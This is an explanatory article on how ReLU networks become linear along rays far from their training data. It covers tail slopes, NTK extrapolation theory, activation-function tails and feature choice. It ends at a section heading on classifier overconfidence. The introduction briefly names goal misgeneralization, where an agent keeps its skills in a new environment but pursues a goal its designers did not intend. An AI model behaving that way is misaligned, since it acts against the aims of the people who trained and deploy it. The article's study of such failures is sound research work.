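# What the geometry of piecewise-linear networks predicts about behaviour far off-distribution

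## What is a piecewise-linear network, and why is it linear far from its data?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants. Training sets those constants, usually so that the function's outputs match known answers on a collection of examples. The most familiar design alternates linear layers, which multiply their input by a matrix of weights and add a vector of biases, with a simple nonlinear function applied separately to each resulting number. Very often that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. A ReLU network computes a piecewise-linear function, meaning that it divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many flat-sided regions, and on each region its output is a matrix times the input plus a constant. Mathematicians call such a map affine and reserve "linear" for the case where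 the constant is zero, but "linear region" is the standard name in machine learning.

The same geometry applies whatever the outputs represent, because it concerns only the map from input numbers to output numbers. An image classifier outputs one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a numerical reward, the network may compute a policy, which maps the agent's observations to an action or to probabilities over actions. It may instead compute a Q-function, which estimates the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state.

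Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a network was trained on and the inputs it receives in use. Inputs that the training distribution would rarely or never produce are called off-distribution, or out-of-distribution (OOD). Training directly constrains the network's function only at the training examples, but the ReLU architecture restricts the function's shape everywhere. Along any straight line leading away from the data, a ReLU network eventually becomes exactly linear, which might make it possible to predict its behaviour on inputs nobody has tested. Goal misgeneralization is one of the failures it would be most useful to predict. It occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them for a goal other than the one its designers trained it for.

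### Regions and masks

Take a network with L hidden layers. Write h₀ = x for the input, and let each hidden layer compute

hₖ = ReLU(Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ), for k = 1, …, L,

with a final linear layer f(x) = W_{L+1}h_L + b_{L+1}. Each component of a hidden layer is a unit, and a unit is active at x if the number entering its ReLU is positive. Now fix an input x and note which units are active. Let Dₖ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit in layer k and a 0 for each inactive one. At this particular x, multiplying by the mask Dₖ has the same effect as applying the ReLU, so the whole network collapses into one affine map:

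f(x) = Vx + a, where V = W_{L+1} D_L W_L ⋯ D₁W₁.

The constant a is the sum of the biases, each multiplied by the masks and weights that follow it. With one hidden layer, a = W₂D₁b₁ + b₂. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) use this form in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, and they point out that convolutional layers, residual connections, average and max pooling, and leaky ReLU all keep the function piecewise affine.

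A linear region is the set of all inputs that share one set of masks, meaning that the same hidden units are on. Inside it, the number entering each unit is an affine function of x, so requiring a given unit to be on (or off) confines x to one side of a flat boundary. The region is the intersection of these half-spaces, one per hidden unit, so it is convex and contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. There are finitely many regions because N units allow at most 2^N patterns of on and off, and usually far fewer occur. Jane Street, a trading firm whose engineers have drawn these regions for small networks, gives the example of eight units in a single layer over a two-dimensional input, where only 37 of the 256 conceivable patterns are feasible.

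### A network with one input

The following network has one input and three hidden units:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1) + 2 ReLU(x − 3).

Below 0 all three units are off and the output is 0. Between 0 and 1 only the first unit is on, and the output is x. At x = 1 the second unit switches on and the output becomes x − 2(x − 1) = 2 − x, so the graph turns downwards, crosses zero at x = 2 and reaches −1 at x = 3. There the third unit switches on and adds 2(x − 3), which gives x − 4. No unit switches on or off beyond x = 3, so the output remains x − 4, with f(100) = 96 and f(1,000,000) = 999,996.

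Computing V and a from the masks gives the same result. Here W₁ is a column of three ones, b₁ = (0, −1, −3), W₂ = (1, −2, 2) and b₂ = 0. Between 1 and 3 the mask keeps the first two units, so V = 1 − 2 = −1 and a = (−2)(−1) = 2. Beyond 3 it keeps all three, so V = 1 − 2 + 2 = 1 and a = 2 − 6 = −4.

### Why every ray ends in one region

With one input, there are only two directions away from the data, but with many inputs there are infinitely many, and it is less obvious that the bending stops along each of them. A ray is the half-line of points tx, with t > 0, that runs from the origin through a fixed input x. The ray lemma of Hein and colleagues states that for every x there is a number α > 0 and a single linear region that contains tx for all t ≥ α.

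The proof needs only the two facts above. Because each region is convex, a ray that leaves it cannot come back, so the ray meets each region in at most one unbroken interval. The regions fill the whole space, so these intervals cover the ray. There are finitely many of them, and finitely many intervals of finite length cannot cover an infinitely long ray. So at least one interval is infinitely long, and the ray stays in that region from the point where the interval begins. Hein and colleagues argue by contradiction from the same facts. A ray that changed region endlessly would have to re-enter a region it had left, which convexity rules out.

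The argument works for any half-line x₀ + tu, where u is the direction and the starting point x₀ need not be the origin. *Know Your Limits* (2020), a study of uncertainty estimates in ReLU classifiers, uses the case where one coordinate grows and the others stay fixed, as when someone enters one value in a patient's record in the wrong unit. There too, the input eventually stays in one unbounded region.

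The proof depends on how a region is defined, and the literature is not consistent about this. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) sets out several competing definitions, some based on patterns of active units and others on the largest sets on which the function itself is affine. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, show that regions defined by active units are always convex, while regions defined by the function need not be, and they remark that much of the literature ignores the difference. For example, the network ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x − 2) − ReLU(x − 3) + ReLU(x − 4) is zero up to 1, rises to a plateau of height 1, and is zero again from 4 onwards. A ray running right from 0 leaves the set where the function is zero and later returns to it, but the proof requires that a ray never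 return to a region it has left. If regions are defined by active units, the two stretches where the function is zero are different regions (all units are off in the first and on in the second), and the proof holds.

### The tail slope

Once the ray has entered its last region, f(tx) = st + c, where c is a constant and s is the tail slope, the constant rate at which the output changes with t. If the network has several outputs, s is a vector with one entry for each. In a classifier, if the entries of s all differ, the class with the largest entry eventually has the largest logit along that ray, and its lead grows without limit.

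One can find s without locating the last region. For positive t, ReLU(tz) = t ReLU(z). Feed tx into the first layer and take out the factor t:

ReLU(W₁tx + b₁) = t ReLU(W₁x + b₁/t).

The second layer receives this vector, and the same step takes t out again, leaving its bias as b₂/t. Continuing to the output, f(tx)/t equals the output at x of a network with the same weights and with every bias divided by t. Let t grow. The biases shrink to zero and, because a network's output depends continuously on its biases, f(tx)/t approaches f₀(x), where f₀ is the original network with all its biases deleted. But f(tx)/t = s + c/t also approaches s. Therefore

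s = f₀(x).

A single evaluation of the bias-free network gives the tail slope in any direction one cares to name.

In the worked example, deleting the biases leaves ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(x) = ReLU(x). At x = 1 this is 1, the slope of x − 4. At x = −1 it is 0, which matches the flat stretch on the left. The ratio f(x)/x approaches 1 as x grows, from 0.96 at x = 100 to 0.9996 at x = 10,000.

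Hertrich, Basu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Lower Bounds on the Depth of ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that deleting the biases changes the output by at most a fixed constant, which is the same for every input, however distant. Their proof bounds the gap layer by layer. After the first linear layer, the networks with and without biases differ by exactly b₁. A ReLU cannot widen this gap, and the next linear layer multiplies it by at most the norm of its weight matrix (the most by which the matrix can stretch a vector) and adds at most the length of its own bias vector. In the worked example, this gives a bound of √10 × 3, or about 9.5, while the true gap never exceeds 4. The bound is loose, but it holds for every input, so the gap becomes negligible relative to an output that grows in proportion to t.

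When the tail slope is zero, the output does not grow, and its limiting value depends on the biases. For one hidden layer, *Two-Layer Random ReLU Networks Can Separate Disjoint Classes* (2026) gives this value as the output bias plus the sum of each unit's bias times its outgoing weight, taken over the units still active far out. On the left of the worked example, no unit is active and the limit is 0.

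Tail slopes already have a practical use outside AI safety. In *Where Does a Logistic Risk Model Fail?*, Ebrahim, Hussein and El-Kotory (2026) train a small convolutional network of 18,273 parameters to detect errors in medical risk models. The network takes a six-by-six map of the risk model's errors and outputs a score that should rise as the errors grow. They prove the tail-slope formula for networks of this kind, including that the slope does not depend on the starting point, and then compute the slope for particular patterns of error. One step-shaped pattern has a slope of 2.20, while its mirror image has a slope of only 1.08. All 250,000 random directions they tested had positive slopes, but a deliberate search found a checkerboard pattern with a slope of −0.28, along which the score falls as the error grows.

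### Linear along rays, but not across them

It would be a mistake to conclude that a ReLU network is one linear function outside some large ball around its data. Hertrich and colleagues give a network with two inputs and three hidden units that computes the larger of the two:

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) = max(x₁, x₂).

A two-input ReLU network with no biases is linear along every ray from the origin, but it can still bend along the diagonal x₁ = x₂, which extends to infinity. A circle around the origin crosses that bend twice, whatever its radius. Bends that extend to infinity are typical. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) shows that in a generic first layer with at least as many units as inputs, an unbounded region of k-dimensional space has at least k faces that extend to infinity. From a great distance, a ReLU network looks like its bias-free version, whose pieces are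 cones that meet at the origin, each with its own affine map.

Earlier work mostly counted a network's linear regions. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, ICLR 2026) studies how the regions connect, calling two regions neighbours if they share a face. It proves two main results for fully connected ReLU networks with almost any choice of weights.

The first is that a region has at most 2d neighbours on average, where d is the number of inputs, regardless of the network's width and depth. This is also the number of faces of a d-dimensional cube. The proof adds the units' boundaries one at a time, with the last layer's boundaries added last. Suppose a new boundary consists of P flat pieces. Each piece cuts one region in two, which adds one region and one face. The new boundary also cuts the old faces it crosses in two, which adds Q more faces. Since the new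 boundary is a (d − 1)-dimensional space divided into P regions, the same theorem in d − 1 dimensions shows that Q is at most (d − 1)P. The step therefore adds at most dP faces and P regions. The total number of faces never exceeds d times the number of regions, and since each face belongs to two regions, the average is at most 2d.

Their second result bounds the distance between regions, counted as the number of faces one must cross to get from one to the other. For a network with L hidden layers of at most m units, the greatest such distance is at most (m + 1)^L, regardless of the number of inputs. The same reasoning applies to rays. A straight line crosses each first-layer boundary at most once, because those boundaries are flat, so it passes through at most m + 1 first-layer regions. Inside each of these, the second-layer boundaries are flat too, so the line crosses each of them at most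 once, and so on through the layers. A ray therefore passes through at most (m + 1)^L regions, the last of which it never leaves. For the worked example the bound is 4, and the full line has exactly four pieces.

Gaines and Bi also enumerated every region of small networks they had trained to separate three clusters of synthetic points. The table gives their averages for networks with four hidden layers of 16 units.

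| Number of inputs | Regions | Average neighbours (limit 2d) | Regions of finite extent | Greatest distance between regions (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,128 | 3.94 (4) | 94% | 81 |
| 3 | about 54,900 | 5.91 (6) | 91% | 82 |
| 4 | about 624,000 | 7.85 (8) | 86% | 76 |
| 5 | about 5.03 million | 9.80 (10) | 84% | 71 |

From the first row to the last, the number of regions grows more than two-thousandfold, while the distance across the network barely changes and stays far below its theoretical upper bound of 17⁴ = 83,521. Only an unbounded region can be the last one on a ray. With five inputs, about 16% of the regions are unbounded, which is roughly 800,000 regions in a network of 64 hidden units. Each could determine the final linear behaviour in some direction.

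For networks with five inputs and two layers of four units, the paper's table lists 31% of regions as finite, but one of the paper's own proofs implies that none are. Four first-layer units can respond to changes in at most four independent directions, so there is a direction in the five-dimensional input space along which the output never changes, and every region extends forever along it. If the other rows contain the same kind of error, unbounded regions are more common than the table suggests.

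For three real datasets, Gaines and Bi located the regions that contained 10,000 sampled training points. These regions tended to have more neighbours than the 2d limit on the overall average. In the two classifiers, which recognised handwritten digits and small photographs, regions with data were more often unbounded than regions in general. In a network that predicted Californian house prices, they were less often unbounded. The suggested explanation is that a classifier places its bends between classes and leaves many examples on the outside, while a regression network has to bend around the examples themselves. If so, the affine map that a classifier fitted to some of its examples may continue unchanged to infinity in certain directions. The evidence is thin, because the classifiers were small (the photograph network was right 64% of the time), the measurements used an internal layer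 with five or ten dimensions instead of the pixels, and the search stopped after eight million regions for the photographs and the house prices.

### Distance and correctness

The ray lemma guarantees that a last region exists but does not specify how far out it begins. Multiplying every bias in a network by 1,000 moves every boundary 1,000 times farther from the origin but leaves the tail slopes unchanged, because they do not depend on the biases. In the worked example, the last bend would move from 3 to 3,000. In some applications, inputs can never get that far. Pixel values, for example, lie between 0 and 1, so a ray through a photograph soon leaves the set of possible photographs. Hein and colleagues note that, because of this limit on pixel values, their results for unbounded inputs do not apply directly to images.

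The ray lemma also does not guarantee that the final line is correct. Suppose that all the training data for the worked example lie between 0 and 3. The third unit, ReLU(x − 3), is then zero on every training example, so changing its outgoing weight from 2 to any number w does not affect the network's outputs on the data or the training loss. Beyond 3, the slope is w − 1, so the graph keeps falling if w = 0, stays level at −1 if w = 1, and rises forever if w = 2. All three networks fit the data equally well and satisfy the ray lemma. Which one training produces depends on the random starting weights and the training procedure, which the lemma does not cover.

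## How soon after the data ends does the linear behaviour begin, and when is it correct?

Many functions fit the same data, so predicting where the last linear region on a ray begins, and the network's slope there, requires a theory of which function gradient descent produces. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The theory of which function it produces is most complete for very wide networks.

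### Very wide networks

A training step that corrects the output at one input also changes the output at others, because all inputs share the same weights. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how much. For inputs x and x′ it is

K(x, x′) = Σⱼ (∂f(x)/∂θⱼ)(∂f(x′)/∂θⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the weights and biases θⱼ. Suppose there are n training inputs x₁, …, xₙ with correct answers y, and let H be the n-by-n matrix of kernel values between them. With squared error as the loss and very small steps, the network's outputs u on the training inputs change at the rate

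du/dt = −H(u − y).

In an ordinary network H changes as the weights change, which makes the equation hard to solve. In the NTK regime, the network is infinitely wide, starts from suitably scaled random weights and takes infinitesimally small steps. H then stays constant throughout training, and the trained network computes

f(x) = c₁K(x, x₁) + ⋯ + cₙK(x, xₙ), with c = H⁻¹y.

This formula leaves out the random network's output before training. It reduces a question about training to one about the shape of K, since f becomes linear along a ray if every K(x, xᵢ) does.

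Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, used this approach to study ReLU networks outside their training data. Their Theorem 1 concerns a network f with one hidden layer, trained in the NTK regime. For any direction v, the average slope of f between tv and (t + h)v approaches a constant as t grows. The constant depends on v and the training data, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The ray lemma cannot give this result, because an infinitely wide network can have infinitely many linear regions and may never become exactly linear.

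The rate comes from the number of hidden units that have yet to switch on or off. In this regime training barely changes a unit's incoming weights w and bias b, so they keep their random starting values, which follow a normal distribution. Along a ray in a unit direction v, the unit switches at t = −b/(w·v), where t(w·v) + b = 0. This switching point is a ratio of two independent normal variables, and the chance that it lies beyond a given distance t is (1/π) arctan(1/t), which is less than 1/(πt). At a distance of 1, a quarter of the units have yet to switch. At 10 the share is 3.2%, and at 100 it is 0.32%.

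### How soon the line begins

Theorem 1 does not specify the constant in front of 1/t, so it allows the linear behaviour to begin either next to the data or far away. Xu and colleagues therefore measured where it begins. They trained finite networks, two or four layers deep and 64 to 512 units wide, on simple nonlinear functions of one, two or eight inputs, in over 2,000 combinations of dataset and settings. For each trained network, they drew 5,000 random directions and found the point where each one left the training region. From there, they evaluated the network at about 100 evenly spaced points, over a distance ten times the radius of the training region, and fitted a straight line to the outputs.

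Fit was measured by R-squared, the share of the variation in the outputs that the line accounts for. More than 96% of the values exceeded 0.99, though the paper's main text gives this as "always". A straight line fitted to x² between 1 and 11 has an R-squared of about 0.956, so a threshold of 0.99 rules out that parabola, but a network with a slight bend just outside the data could still pass.

If the tail is a straight line, it can match only targets that are nearly straight along each ray. As expected, the networks failed on quadratic functions, sums of cosines and sums of square roots when the training inputs lay within 0.5 or 1 of zero in each coordinate and the test inputs reached 10. They succeeded on linear targets across a wide range of settings. With suitable settings only, they also succeeded on the sum of absolute values |x₁| + ⋯ + |x_d|, which bends at the origin but is straight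 along every ray from it.

### What the architecture forces and what training selects

A finite ReLU network eventually becomes linear along every ray, but the architecture doesn't determine the slope. *Bridging the Gap Between Approximation and Learning* (Hong and Kratsios, 2024) proves that for any N data points with a single input variable, a ReLU network of width about 2√N can pass through every point, join neighbouring points with straight segments, and stay constant beyond the first and last points. A network can therefore fit points from a steep line perfectly and still be flat beyond them.

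Gradient descent tends to produce a different function, one that continues at roughly the slope it had at the edge of the data. In the previous section's example, when all the data lie between 0 and 3, the third unit's weights have no effect on the loss, so gradient descent doesn't change them. The NTK formula ignores the random starting function, so such a unit contributes nothing, as if its outgoing weight were w = 0, and the graph keeps falling beyond 3 as it did before. Bends outside the data can still come from units that are active on every training example and switch off farther out. In a finite network, the random starting weights of the unused units add some more bends.

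The NTK regime is an idealisation. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, point out that networks of finite width are not equivalent to a fixed kernel, since their kernel changes during training, and that the best real networks outperform such fixed kernels by wide margins. For the networks people use, the direct evidence of early linearity therefore comes from the regressions, which were done on small networks and toy functions. Theorem 1 offers an explanation for those results but does not show that larger networks behave the same way.

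### Direction coverage

A linear tail can match a linear target g(x) = β·x exactly, but whether it does depends on the directions in which the training data lie. For example, when the one-input network f(x) = a ReLU(x) + b ReLU(−x) is trained on the target 2x, positive examples fix a = 2 but have no effect on b, because the second unit outputs zero on all of them. If b starts at 0, the trained function equals 2x for every positive x, however large, but stays at zero for every negative x. A single example at x = −1 would fix b = −2 and make the function correct everywhere.

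Xu and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the training set contains d mutually perpendicular inputs and their negatives, 2d examples in all, then a network with one hidden layer in the NTK regime learns β·x exactly, for every input. Any input activates half of the randomly oriented hidden units, so if every unit contributes 2β·x when it is active, the average over all units is β·x. Among all the functions of this kind that fit the data, the trained one has the smallest total squared weight, and the proof shows that this function has the required form when the examples come in opposite pairs. They also computed the kernel solution for 100 randomly rotated training sets, and the test error was zero to machine precision.

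Their Theorem 2 replaces the hand-picked examples with a condition on directions. If the training distribution includes a connected set of inputs that meets every ray from the origin, the trained function converges to β·x as the number of examples grows. A cube or sphere around the origin is enough, and its size doesn't matter because the proof for 2d examples leaves out the biases, and the value of a bias-free network at one point of a ray determines its value along the whole ray.

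Experiments with ordinary finite networks showed the same pattern. The training inputs ranged up to 5 or 10 in each coordinate and the test inputs up to 20 or 50. With 10,000 training examples covering all directions, the errors were small under most settings. The errors became much larger when the team removed directions from the training data, either by fixing the first coordinate at 0.1 or by restricting some coordinates to only positive or only negative values.

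No method can learn an input's effect from data in which that input is fixed. If the data include only positive inputs, ordinary linear regression still recovers β because it fits just one slope per input. A ReLU network can have a different slope for negative values, so it needs examples of both signs.

Real data rarely meet this condition. Pixel values are never negative, so raw photographs all lie in one corner of the input space. Subtracting the average image centres the data on the origin but still leaves most directions empty, and spurious correlations between features leave gaps in others. But a sample does not have to cover every part of the space. Some of the successful networks had 32 inputs, which allow more than four billion combinations of signs, and they learned from 10,000 examples.

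### The tails of different activation functions

If the target is curved, the shape of the error far from the training data depends on the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) fitted x² on the interval [−3, 3] with three networks of 64 hidden units that differed only in their activation function, and evaluated them on [−6, 6]. All three matched x² almost exactly inside the training interval and departed from it immediately outside.

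The ReLU network extends its final slope. Since x² has slope 6 at x = 3, the network continues roughly along the tangent 6x − 9, and its error is about (x − 3)², which is 9 at x = 6 and about 38,800 at x = 200. More data from the same interval cannot remove this error. In another experiment, Rocha and colleagues fitted x² with only twelve ReLU units and increased the number of training points from 5 to 150. The error inside the interval fell from 0.399 to 0.052, although the number of bends rose only from 10 to 12. The additional points improved the positions of the bends inside the interval, but bends outside it would not have reduced the training error.

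The sigmoid function rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shape and flattens at both ends, so far from the data every unit is close to 0 or 1 and the output levels off. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, prove that networks built from sigmoid units, or from the similar tanh units, approach a constant exponentially fast on each side. They say this happens as the input nears the border of the training range, but their proof does not show how far out it happens. In the network fitted to x², the output more than doubled beyond the border, from 9 at the edge of the data to plateaus near 20 and 23.

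GELU is the function xΦ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Many transformers, the networks behind current language models, use it or a close variant. GELU is close to x for large positive x and close to zero for large negative x. The trained GELU network grew on both sides, with tail slopes of +5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left, even though GELU itself flattens on the left. At x = 200 and x = −200, the network's outputs were about 1,100 and 1,180, while the target is 40,000 at both points.

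The reason is that units can face in either direction. A unit with a positive incoming weight grows to the right, and a unit with a negative one grows to the left. The sum of one of each is

xΦ(x) + (−x)Φ(−x) = x(2Φ(x) − 1),

which approaches |x| in both directions. Of the 64 trained units, 34 had positive incoming weights and 30 had negative ones. Rocha and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15 networks of between 4 and 128 units, and 14 of them grew on both sides. In the exception, every incoming weight ended up positive, and the left tail was flat.

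The tail-slope formula for ReLU networks leads to the same conclusion. A GELU unit never differs from a ReLU unit by more than about 0.17, so a GELU network with one hidden layer stays within a fixed distance of the ReLU network with the same weights. The two networks therefore have the same tail slopes. Within the tested range of [−6, 6], the GELU network was the closest of the three to x².

An activation function that resembles the target can make the tail correct. Xu and colleagues found that tanh networks extrapolated a tanh target if the training range was wide enough, and that two-layer networks whose units square their input extrapolated quadratic functions. Four-layer networks with the same units failed, because repeated squaring produces polynomials of higher degree. Layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations to a fixed size, also changes the tail. *Just One Layer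 Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) uses NTK theory to show that a single layer normalisation keeps the trained network's output bounded at any distance and for any training set.

### Representing the target and observing it

Rocha and colleagues use the target |x| as a positive control because their account predicts that a ReLU network can extrapolate it correctly. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), a ReLU network can represent it exactly. They report that a network trained on an interval containing the bend at 0 extrapolates with essentially zero error. This supports their explanation of the failure on x², since the only change is to a target the network can represent exactly.

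A network that can represent |x| may still fail to learn it beyond the training data. When Xu and colleagues trained networks on |x| with different training settings, one continued the function correctly and another did not.

The data must also show where the target bends. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with 50 teeth, but if the training data cover only three of them, they contain no information about the other 47. Rocha and colleagues call the two requirements representability (the network can express the target) and observability (the data determine which of the functions it can express is the right one). For a piecewise-linear target, they take observability to mean that every bend lies inside the training region.

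That condition is not quite sufficient. Suppose the true function in the worked example has no bend from 3 onwards. All its bends are then inside the training region, but the data are as consistent with w = 2 as with the correct w = 0. Gradient descent favours w = 0 because it tends not to add bends where there are no data.

### Finite data never fixes the continuation

The same difficulty affects every method of learning from data. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, give a general argument. Suppose all the data come from a window that ends at the point b, and compare two candidates for the process that generated them:

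P₁(x) = 0 and P₂(x) = max(0, r(x − b)).

The two functions are identical inside the window, and beyond it the gap between them grows at rate r. No amount of data from the window can distinguish them, even with perfect measurements. P₂ is a ReLU unit that switches on at the edge of the data.

With noisy measurements, the candidates need not even be identical inside the window. Let their root-mean-square difference there be at most ε, and let each of n measurements carry normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. Aguilar and colleagues prove that for any method of choosing between the two, there is at least one candidate that the method identifies correctly with a probability of no more than

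Φ(√n ε / 2σ).

For n = 200, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.071, this limit is 84%. If the candidates differ by only 0.01, it falls to 56%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Cross-validation, which tests a model on held-back training data, has the same limit because the held-back data come from the same window.

When there are many measurements and little noise, as in several of the paper's own experiments, the limit approaches 100% and so rules out very little. One can then tell two named candidates apart, but there are always others, such as P₂, that match the true process throughout the window and differ from it outside. Any extrapolation therefore requires an assumption that the data do not contain.

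### Building the nonlinearity into the architecture

One way to supply that assumption is to build the nonlinear part of the answer into the network, so training only has to find the linear part. Xu and colleagues use this idea to explain why graph neural networks sometimes extrapolate well. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, and a graph neural network stores a list of numbers for each node. In each round, a small network computes a message from each of a node's neighbours, and the node combines these messages, usually by adding them.

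Finding the shortest path through a graph is a good example. The classical Bellman–Ford algorithm keeps an estimate d(u) of the distance from the starting point to each node u, and repeatedly replaces it with

d(u) = min over neighbours v of [d(v) + length of the edge from v to u].

If the graph network combines messages by taking their minimum, the small network inside it only has to learn the sum in the brackets, which is linear. If it adds the messages instead, the small network has to approximate the minimum, which is nonlinear, and Theorem 1 implies that the approximation will probably fail outside the training range. Xu and colleagues trained both versions on graphs of 20 to 40 nodes with edge lengths between 1 and 5, and tested them on graphs of 50 to 70 nodes with lengths up to 10. Only the version that took minimums extrapolated well, although the two differed much less on graphs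 like those in training.

For a simpler task, finding the largest number of neighbours that any node in a graph has, they prove in the NTK regime that a network that adds at every stage does not extrapolate well, while one that takes a maximum at the end learns the task exactly if the training graphs are varied enough. Graphs in which every node has the same number of neighbours, such as cycles, do not meet this condition, and networks trained on them had larger errors. Variety of graph structure is the counterpart of direction coverage for ordinary inputs.

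*Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (2025) strengthens the case for taking minimums. It shows that if training also penalises the number of weights in use, the global minimum of the training objective implements the Bellman–Ford algorithm. This result does not establish how reliably training reaches that global minimum.

The designer can instead put the nonlinearity into the input. Xu and colleagues trained a graph network to predict the motion of bodies under gravity, then tested it on heavier bodies and shorter distances than any in training. It extrapolated poorly when given only masses, positions and velocities. They then added an input for each pair of bodies: the mass of one multiplied by the vector between them, divided by the cube of their distance. This added no information, since it can be computed from the other inputs, but extrapolation improved.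 The new input is Newton's law of gravitation without the constant, so they had supplied the form of the law, and the network still had to learn the constant and add up the forces.

### Features that select the continuation

Aguilar and colleagues tested how far such choices determine what happens outside the data. Their target was sin(x), with training data between −π and π and test data between π and 3π. A polynomial with terms up to x⁹ stays within 1.1% of the sine on the training interval but reaches about 796 at x = 3π, where the sine is zero. A network of tanh units given x as its input had an average error of 0.3% on the training interval and 156% on the test interval, relative to the average size of the target. An identical network given sin(x) and cos(x) instead had an error of 0.3% on both. These features map every test input to a point on the unit circle that the training data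 already covered, so the network no longer has to extrapolate.

Pretrained models depend on such choices too. TabPFN, a model pretrained to make predictions from tables, had an error of 226% outside the interval when given x and 0.1% when given the sine and cosine, with the same weights. TimesFM, a pretrained forecasting model, came within about 9% of the sine without any added features. But when given values from the polynomial, it forecast a sine again and missed the polynomial's continuation almost entirely. Pretraining had evidently biased it toward periodic continuations, which helps only when the process is periodic.

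Another experiment compares x² with the exponential 4^(x−1). Both equal 1 at x = 1 and 4 at x = 2, and they stay close between those points, but at x = 10 x² is 100 and the exponential is 262,144. The researchers drew noisy data from each on [1, 2], took logarithms, fitted straight lines, and tested the fits on [2, 10]. A straight line relating log y to log x corresponds to a power law, and one relating log y to x corresponds to an exponential.

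| Source of the data | Coordinates of the fit | Error inside [1, 2] | Error on [2, 10] measured against x² | Error on [2, 10] measured against the exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | log x, log y | 1.0% | 3.2% | 99.8% |
| x² | x, log y | 3.2% | over 9,999% | 13.5% |
| Exponential | log x, log y | 3.1% | 5.6% | 99.8% |
| Exponential | x, log y | 1.1% | over 9,999% | 12.8% |

The coordinates almost completely determined the continuation, whichever process had produced the data. Errors inside the window were about three times smaller with the correct coordinates, so a careful analyst who had thought of both possibilities might have chosen correctly.

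Giving a network the right features is also not enough by itself. Kepler's third law gives a planet's orbital period from its distance to its star and the star's mass, and it is linear in the logarithms of these quantities. Aguilar and colleagues fitted models to 1,881 known planets that orbit within 0.5 astronomical units of their stars (half the distance from the Earth to the Sun), and tested them on 481 planets farther out. Linear regression on the logarithms had an error of 3.8% and recovered exponents of 1.493 and −0.493, close to the law's 1.5 and −0.5. A neural network given the same logarithms had an error of 61%, not much better than the 79% of a network given the raw numbers. The logarithm of a distance below 0.5 is always negative, so unless the researchers recentred the inputs, missing directions in the training data may partly explain the network's error.

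The designer therefore has to know a good deal in advance, which in these experiments included the period of the sine, the form of Kepler's law and the fact that a linear model should go on top of the features. Learning the features does not reliably replace this knowledge. When a network had to repeat a periodic sequence, features with the exact period gave almost no error beyond the training length. Features with adjustable frequencies could have expressed the same period, but training did not reliably find it.

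A little data from outside the training range can help choose among candidate feature sets. Aguilar and colleagues scored four feature sets for sin(x) on a narrow strip just outside the range and picked the correct one in all 300 trials, while cross-validation inside the range picked it in 81%. The method requires measurements from the strip, and the correct set must be among the candidates.

### Must the representation be exact?

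Rocha and colleagues go further and argue that a model generalises beyond its training distribution only if its computation has the same structure as the process that generated the data. On this view, a fitted approximation does not generalise, however accurate it is on the training data. If generalising means being correct at every distance, this is nearly true by definition, because two different functions must differ somewhere. But most applications only need the error to stay below some tolerance over a limited range. The tangent 6x − 9, for example, stays within 10% of x² up to about x = 4.4, well outside the training interval.

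Hong and Kratsios prove that, for any target that changes by at most L per unit of distance, some ReLU network approximates it closely on the unit cube. Outside the cube, that network's error exceeds its error inside by at most L times the distance to the cube. The theorem only establishes that such a network exists, and training may produce a worse one. Still, it shows that an approximation can remain useful near its data without sharing the target's structure.

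Rocha and colleagues acknowledge some exceptions. If the target levels off, a sigmoid network that levels off at a nearby value has a small error at any distance, even though it has learned nothing about the region. They also apply their claim that errors grow without limit only to networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation, because many deep networks with high-dimensional inputs drift towards a constant output instead.

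Inexact models have extrapolated better than their rivals in other experiments too. Dakhmouche and Gorji summed sigmoid networks of different depths and reduced the average squared error outside the training range from 1.172 to 0.082 on a sine, and from 0.218 to 0.149 on a quadratic. The sum of such networks still approaches a constant, so by their theorem the improvement on these two targets cannot last at large distances. On a tanh target, which the standard network already extrapolated well, the error rose from 0.0018 to 0.0076.

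Aguilar and colleagues trained a network to detect tumours in tissue images from three hospitals and tested it on images from another hospital that stains its samples differently. They scored it by the probability that it ranks a random tumour image above a random healthy one. The score was 0.754 on the original images and 0.984 after they corrected the colours with a physical model of how dyes absorb light. A generic correction, standardising the colour channels of each image, did as well, with a score of 0.987.

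An approximately correct assumption can also do harm. The same researchers built a periodic task with four interacting inputs, for which they knew the ideal features. When they applied those features to only some of the inputs, the error outside the training range was between 0.50 and 0.60, compared with 0.35 for a network with no special features. In a related test, they set the frequency of the features 10% too low. The error outside the training range was then 0.258, compared with 0.008 for the exact features and 0.554 for none. Inside the training range, the network with the wrong frequency had an error of 0.004, half that of the network with the right one.

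## Why do classifiers become certain far from their data, and can this be prevented?

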